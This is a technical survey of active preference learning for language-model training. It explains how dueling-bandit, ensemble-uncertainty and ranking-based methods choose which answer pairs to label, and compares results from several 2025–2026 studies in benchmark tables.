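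The dueling bandit setting matches language model training only imperfectly. A bandit's arms exist before the first round, but a language model generates new answers, and therefore new arms, for each prompt. The model also changes during training, so early comparisons may describe answers it no longer gives. The largest difference is that regret matters little when only paid raters see the poor answers. The goal is a good final model, and a rule that keeps regret low during labelling may not produce the best one.

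### InstructGPT's rankings

For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The developers then split each ranking into all the pairs it implied. Tang and Feng (2025) criticise this practice in *Beyond Pairwise* because it can distort the original preferences.

Nine answers to a prompt form 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because it was trained on the same answers repeatedly, so they put all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch. This stopped the overfitting, but the pairs were still not independent.

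Many later systems collect only one comparison per prompt. They use the reward model's uncertainty to decide which two answers to compare, or whether to collect a comparison at all.

### How an ensemble picks a pair

Many of these systems measure uncertainty by how much the scores from an ensemble of reward models differ. Training a hundred copies of a large model would take too much compute, so *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) attaches 100 small scoring networks to one shared model of nine billion parameters, making it less than 5% larger. Each network combines a trainable part with a fixed random part. The random parts differ, so the networks' scores also differ at first, and they converge mainly for the kinds of answer that the data cover.

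For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. Every network predicts the chance that one answer beats the other, and the algorithm asks about the pair whose predictions vary most. With four networks instead of 100, the predictions might be:

| Pair | Predictions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical answers | 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00005 |
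| A good answer and a bad one | 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.0001 |
| Two different approaches | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.065 |

A rule that selects the least predictable duel could not distinguish the first pair from the third, although only the third is very informative. In one example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

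After every 64 comparisons, the algorithm updates both the reward model and the language model. The reward model learns from the disputed pairs, while most of the language model's updates use unlabeled pairs that contain one answer with a high estimated reward and one with a low estimated reward.

With this method, Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. Choosing the comparisons actively accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction. The ordinary version collected all its comparisons from the original model before training began, and continuous updating did much better even with randomly chosen pairs. The system also adds a small positive constant to the training signal, which prevents a collapse in performance that earlier online methods suffered.

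Asghari and colleagues simulated all the raters, using a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Bradley–Terry formula. They also project that their method would do as well with a million comparisons as ordinary RLHF would with a billion, a 1,000-fold saving. To get that figure, they extended a fitted curve for ordinary RLHF to 5,000 times as many comparisons as they tested.

### ActiveUltraFeedback

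Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared selection rules much more broadly in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They had 30 open-weight models from 12 families answer each prompt in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. An ensemble estimated the quality of the 30 answers, a selection rule picked two, and a judge compared them. The ensemble then learned from the results before the next batch of prompts.

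A large language model, rather than a person, judged each duel. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average won.

| Rule | Pair selected | Answers judged per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random answers and one of the other three | 4 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 30 |
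| DeltaQwen | Answers from a large and a small Qwen model, with the large one assumed to win | 0 |
| InfoMax | The pair whose result is most uncertain | 2 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | The best answer under each of two posterior draws | 2 |
| MaxMinLCB | The answer with the best worst-case chance of winning, and its most dangerous rival | 2 |
| DRTS | The best answer under one posterior draw and the worst under another | 2 |
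| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 2 |

InfoMax, Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits. Melikidze and colleagues designed Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) and DeltaUCB. Both build on an earlier hypothesis that the difference in quality between two paired answers matters more for training than the quality of either one.

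To test each dataset, they used it to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The next table shows the change from the starting model in points, with all scores out of 100. GSM8K tests mathematics, IFEval tests following instructions, TruthfulQA tests resistance to common falsehoods, and AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge to compare the model's answers with reference answers. RewardBench 2 applies only to the reward model.

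| Rule | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of the four | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | +3.9 | +2.5 | +5.5 | +3.0 | +3.7 | +29.5 |
| Random | +2.4 | +2.8 | +5.6 | +7.7 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | +3.7 | −0.1 | +3.9 | +7.2 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| MaxMin | +2.2 | −1.6 | **+15.0** | +28.9 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | **+5.5** | +4.7 | +13.0 | **+31.6** | **+13.7** | +10.0 |
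| InfoMax | +1.1 | +1.9 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | +1.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 | +3.7 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | +1.5 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +2.7 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | **+5.5** | **+5.0** | +14.3 | +25.9 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | +4.0 | +2.5 | +13.7 | +28.1 | +12.0 | **+33.9** |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points on the four fine-tuning tests, or below 2 points on RewardBench 2, as noise. By that standard, all three dueling rules produced worse fine-tuned models than random selection did. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB also produced worse reward models.

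Most of the lead that DRTS and DeltaUCB have comes from TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. On mathematics and instructions, DeltaUCB did no better than the original dataset. DeltaQwen used no judgments and had the highest mean score, mainly because of AlpacaEval 2. But its reward model was by far the worst, and its fine-tuning results dropped sharply when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, two other training methods.

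The claim that one-sixth of the data is enough applies to fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than models fine-tuned on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule or by the dueling rules. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full dataset collected without active selection.

The method saves only on labeling. For 10,000 prompts, the 30 models still write 300,000 answers, but the judge needs to see only 20,000 of them. The method is therefore most attractive when a label costs far more than an answer, as it would if a doctor had to check medical advice.

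### Why a wide gap can beat a close contest

The dueling rules, Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB, worked as intended. They found strong answers and compared them with other strong answers, which keeps regret low when every weak answer adds to it. DRTS and DeltaUCB also picked strong winners but paired them with much weaker losers. The difference in training results therefore seems to come mainly from the rejected answers.

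DPO learns from the difference between the two answers in a pair. If both answers are excellent, they may differ in little more than wording, and the label is close to random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with weight 4 beats one with weight 3.5 only 53% of the time, so 47% of labels would train the language model to prefer the worse answer. If the weaker answer had weight 0.5 instead, only 11% of labels would do so.

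This is compatible with the earlier result that lopsided contests reveal little about the coefficients of a reward model. A label that the ensemble can predict can still help train the language model, which may not yet favour the better answer. Limiting regret during labelling, reducing uncertainty about rewards and finding useful training data are separate objectives, and a rule for choosing comparisons that does well on one can do badly on another.

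Whether the dueling rules fail also depends on the training method. Double Thompson Sampling and random selection did far better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, though only on large datasets. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best rules and needed far fewer pairs. These two rules also did well with three other prompt collections, although the original labels in a dataset curated for reward modelling still produced better reward models.

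A label may not be worth paying for when a wide gap makes the result almost certain. DeltaQwen does without such labels, and Asghari and colleagues use their reward model's own scores for most updates to the language model.

### Asking only when the ensemble disagrees

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) apply this idea to whole prompts in *AERO*. Their algorithm requests external labels for prompts where the ensemble's members disagree and uses the ensemble's own labels for the rest.

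For each prompt, the language model writes 20 answers and every member of the ensemble votes for its favourite. The algorithm measures disagreement by the entropy of the votes,

− sum over answers of v ln v,

where v is an answer's share of the votes. Ten votes for the same answer give 0, and a split of five, three and two gives 1.03. The algorithm then divides each batch of prompts into a high group and a low group, placing the cut where the two groups differ most. The threshold therefore adapts to each batch.

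On a prompt in the high group, the algorithm picks one ensemble member at random and takes the answer that member scores highest. It pairs this with the answer whose estimated difference in reward from it varies most across the ensemble, then requests a label for the pair. On a prompt in the low group, it picks the pair with the most confident prediction and uses that prediction as the label. These predicted labels train only the language model, because using them on the ensemble would train it on its own predictions.

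AERO also discards pairs that seem inherently close, while keeping those on which the ensemble's members disagree. It computes the entropy of each member's prediction and discards a pair when the average exceeds 0.6. If two members both predict 0.5, the mean entropy is 0.69, so AERO discards the pair. Predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 also average 0.5, but their mean entropy is only 0.33, so AERO keeps the pair.

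Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with three methods:

- **Online DPO** compares two random answers from the current model and pays for every label.
- **COPO** adds a bonus to the training objective for exploring unfamiliar answers.
- **SEA**, AERO's closest predecessor, uses an ensemble to choose pairs and supply some labels, but does not choose which prompts deserve a paid one.

The table shows the final win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, with the number of paid labels in brackets.

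| Method | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 12.9% (64,000) | 8.8% (64,000) | 40.5% (38,400) |
| COPO | 12.5% (64,000) | 11.1% (64,000) | 38.9% (38,400) |
| SEA | 14.2% (45,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
| AERO | 15.3% (31,500) | 11.7% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and less than half as many as online DPO. Its win rate was clearly higher than SEA's only for the Qwen model, so its main benefit is reaching a similar win rate with fewer labels. The figures for the largest model come from a single run.

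The labels came from a reward model, whose judgments are always consistent. Human raters sometimes contradict themselves, and a noisy label on a disputed prompt would be less informative, so the saving could be smaller with human labels.

### Which labels make a better reward model?

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study a narrower task. They start with a fixed pool of prompts, each with two answers, and want a reward model that predicts the preferred answer in every pair. The algorithm chooses which pairs to label but can't widen the gap between the two answers in a pair.

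For each pair, it estimates the difference in utility and a margin of error. Its measure of remaining uncertainty is

margin of error − size of the estimated difference.

A positive value means that either answer could still be the better one. Suppose three pairs have these estimates:

| Pair | Estimated difference | Margin of error | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
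| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A rule that selects the pair with the widest margin of error would choose pair 1, even though its winner is already clear. A rule that selects the most evenly matched pair would choose pair 3. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses pair 2, where a label can help most to determine the winner.

The advantage can be large when a few pairs are much closer in utility than the rest. Suppose there are d pairs, where labelling one gives no information about the others, and all have a utility difference of 1 except one with a difference of ε. The widest-margin rule keeps labelling every pair until it has determined which option is better in the closest one, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 50 pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the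 widest-margin rule needs 5,000 labels and Zhao and Jun's rule needs 150.

They tested the rule on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. A small language model supplied fixed features, and the algorithm learned only how to weight them, from batches of 50 labels. The baselines were:

- random selection;
- the closest estimated contest;
- the widest margin of error;
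- D-optimal design, which picks pairs to shrink the overall uncertainty about the weights;
- selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first whose result is still in doubt.

Averaged over 50 runs, Zhao and Jun's rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while the closest-contest rule started slowly and nearly caught up. These results compare accuracy at the same number of labels, so they don't directly show what percentage of labels the rule would save.

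In a second test, every reward model picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the choices. Zhao and Jun's rule again did better on average than every baseline, but its lead over D-optimal design was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

A simulation with 100 artificial pairs shows how the closest-contest rule can fail. Forty of the pairs had small differences in utility that depended on much the same combination of features. Most of the labels went to these pairs, so they provided little information about the features that separated the other 60.

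These results favour labelling comparisons whose outcome is uncertain, whereas ActiveUltraFeedback favours pairs with a wide gap in quality. The findings conflict less than they appear to because they concern different outcomes. Zhao and Jun measure whether a reward model ranks a fixed pool correctly, while the largest gains in ActiveUltraFeedback came from fine-tuning, where the language model also learns from each pair what to imitate and what to avoid. Zhao and Jun leave open how a more accurate reward model affects the language model trained with it.

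### How hard is random selection to beat?

Random selection needs no ensemble and avoids the near-duplicates that can fill a batch of pairs chosen for their uncertainty. In ActiveUltraFeedback, random selection gave better fine-tuning results than all three dueling rules. For reward models, it scored only 3.4 points below DRTS, with a noise margin of 2 points. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that reward models benefit more from varied pairs than from pairs with wide gaps in quality.

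AERO, by contrast, provides the best-controlled evidence that the choice of which prompts to label matters. Singhal and colleagues compared it with a version that chose prompts at random, with the same average share of paid labels and everything else unchanged. AERO had a higher average win rate at every shared budget and did better overall in each of the three pairs of runs.

Zhao and Jun's rule also beat random selection on labels from real people, but an untested uncertainty rule is not a safe replacement for random selection. A developer could reserve some of the budget for random pairs and check whether the more complicated rule improves results enough to justify the extra work.

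### Training directly on rankings

Tang and Feng's Ranked Choice Preference Optimization extends DPO to winner and top-m feedback, so a developer who has collected rankings does not have to split them into pairs.

DPO treats the language model as its own reward model. The implied weight of an answer is

θ = (probability under the new model / probability under the original model)^β,

apart from a factor that is the same for every answer to the prompt and therefore cancels out. The setting β controls how far the new model may move from the original. DPO puts these weights into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model to make the observed choices as likely as possible. Tang and Feng put them into the Plackett–Luce formula instead, which handles the winner of a set or its top m answers.

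They also use a model called Mallows-RMJ, which depends on the order of the answers but not on the distances between them:

P(i wins in S) ∝ φ^(number of answers in S that are better than i),

with φ between 0 and 1. With φ = 1/2, the best of three answers wins with probability 4/7, the second with 2/7 and the third with 1/7. These are the same as the Plackett–Luce probabilities for weights of 4, 2 and 1. In duels, however, the better answer always wins with probability 2/3. The best answer therefore beats the worst 67% of the time instead of 80%, and the model does not satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

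Tang and Feng generated several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and used a reward model to rank them. They then trained Llama 3 8B in different ways and had GPT-4.1 mini judge the results, which the table gives as win rates in per cent. The winner and top-two rows use sets of five answers.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback test prompts |
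|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| SimPO, pairs | **44.2** | 38.8 | 33.5 | 50.2 |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
| Plackett–Luce, winner | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
| Mallows-RMJ, winner | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 67.6 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 42.0 | **53.0** | **37.2** | **68.9** |

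Splitting the rankings into pairs did worse than ordinary DPO on every measure. Ranking the top two from a set of five implies seven pairs, including first against second. The results of ActiveUltraFeedback suggest that such close pairs may be poor training data for DPO.

The best ranking-based method raised the unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.2% to 53.0%, but replacing Bradley–Terry with Mallows-RMJ on ordinary pairs produced two thirds of that gain. After adjustment for length, the gain over DPO shrinks to 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.4, and SimPO scores higher than the ranking-based method. Longer answers may therefore account for much of the unadjusted gain.

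More detailed rankings did not always help. With Plackett–Luce, using the top two places gave slightly worse results than using only the winner on three of the four measures. With Mallows-RMJ, using the top two gave better results than using only the winner, but adding third and fourth place lowered both AlpacaEval scores and changed Arena-Hard results by half a point or less. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places add noise because they are harder to order reliably. Training took 3.5 hours with sets of five and 2.3 hours with pairs.

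Results were mixed on two other language models, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The Mallows-RMJ method with the top two had a lower length-adjusted score than DPO on Gemma 2 9B and a lower Arena-Hard score than SimPO on Mistral 7B, but it led on the remaining measures.

These experiments concern how to use an existing ranking. M-AUPO chooses which answers to put in the set before they are ranked, so the two methods could in principle be used together.

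### Ranking language models

The same tools can compare finished models. On public leaderboards, people judge which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) try to produce a full ranking from far fewer judgments. The language models are the arms, and the algorithm chooses which two to compare and on which prompt.

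To compare two models, the algorithm keeps an evidence score for each, starting at 1. After each judgment, it multiplies the winner's score by a number above 1 and the loser's by a number below 1. It stops when either score reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate. For an error rate of 5%, that threshold is 20. With factors of 1.5 and 0.5, a model would pass it after eight straight wins, with a score of 25.6.

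If the two models are equally good, each judgment multiplies a running total by a factor that averages 1, and a theorem about such processes shows that the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds however often the algorithm checks the total, so the method avoids the extra false positives that ordinary significance tests produce when a bandit algorithm decides how much data to collect.

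The algorithm favours prompts likely to produce a clear preference. A language model predicts which prompts will do so from their text and earlier results. To stop this choice from biasing the comparison, the algorithm also multiplies the evidence by p/q, where p is the prompt's normal share of the test and q is the algorithm's probability of choosing it. A prompt picked at twice its normal rate has its factor halved.

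A standard sorting method, such as quicksort, determines which models to compare next. With 46 models there are 1,035 pairs, but sorting needs only a fraction of them. The algorithm also allows a higher error rate on pairs that take many comparisons to separate, especially when the models are so close that a mistake would hardly matter.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by drawing judgments from three existing datasets. They scored each ranking by how well it agreed with all the pairwise data, where a random order scores 50%.

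| Dataset | Models | Share of judgments used | Agreement | Bradley–Terry on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The loss is larger than it looks, at about an eighth of the full ranking's advantage over a random order on LMArena. Much of the saving comes from sorting and early stopping. Even when every pair had the same error rate, quicksort used only 12% to 30% of the judgments.

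The choice of prompts contributed less. Choosing them actively required fewer judgments than sampling them uniformly in 57% to 59% of trials, and on LMArena the result is within about one standard error of 50%. A rule that targeted the prompts with the most uncertain preferences beat uniform sampling in only 12% to 38% of trials. When people split evenly on a prompt, their answers do little to show which model is better, however uncertain each answer is.

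### Searching for a better answer

Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duel-Evolve*, use duels to improve the answer to a single question without training anything. One language model writes the candidate answers and also judges them. Each generation has three steps:

1. The algorithm fits a Bradley–Terry posterior to all the comparisons so far, which gives every candidate an estimated utility and a margin of error.
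2. It draws utilities from the posterior, in a version of Double Thompson Sampling, and has the language model compare the candidates that come out on top.
3. It shows the language model several of the better candidates with their estimated utilities and asks for new ones, which join the pool.

The list of arms therefore grows throughout the search. To save comparisons, the algorithm sets aside any candidate whose upper confidence bound is below the highest lower bound. It also shows the model some recent candidates so that new ideas are considered.

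The model judges every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the algorithm keeps the result only if both judgments agree. This removes many errors caused by position but exaggerates differences in quality. If A beats B with probability 2/3 and the judgments are independent, A wins both times with probability 4/9 and B with probability 1/9, so the recorded odds are 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. The ranking of the candidates stays the same, but the posterior puts too much probability on large gaps between them.

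On 150 multiple-choice problems from MathBench, a model with four billion parameters rose from 57% to 90% correct within ten generations and reached 94% by the 64th. The strongest alternative was more than 20 points behind. On 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a larger model solved 37.4%, over 12 points more than two other methods that refine answers repeatedly. Generating many separate answers and choosing between them with duels scored closer to 37.4%, so part of the benefit comes from the comparisons alone. On the programming problems, every method that refined answers repeatedly also had outside feedback from a few public test cases.

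The search takes far more computation than producing a single answer. On MathBench, each generation adds 12 candidates, so 150 generations produce 1,800 candidates for one problem, and comparing them takes more computation still. Stopping after ten generations would keep about 90% of the improvement.

The method also depends on the model being better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. Karlekar and colleagues warn that the search will amplify any systematic bias in the judge, such as a preference for confident answers over correct ones. An experimenter can check answers in mathematics and programming afterwards, but in a summary or a conversation, a growing preference for confident prose could look like steady progress.
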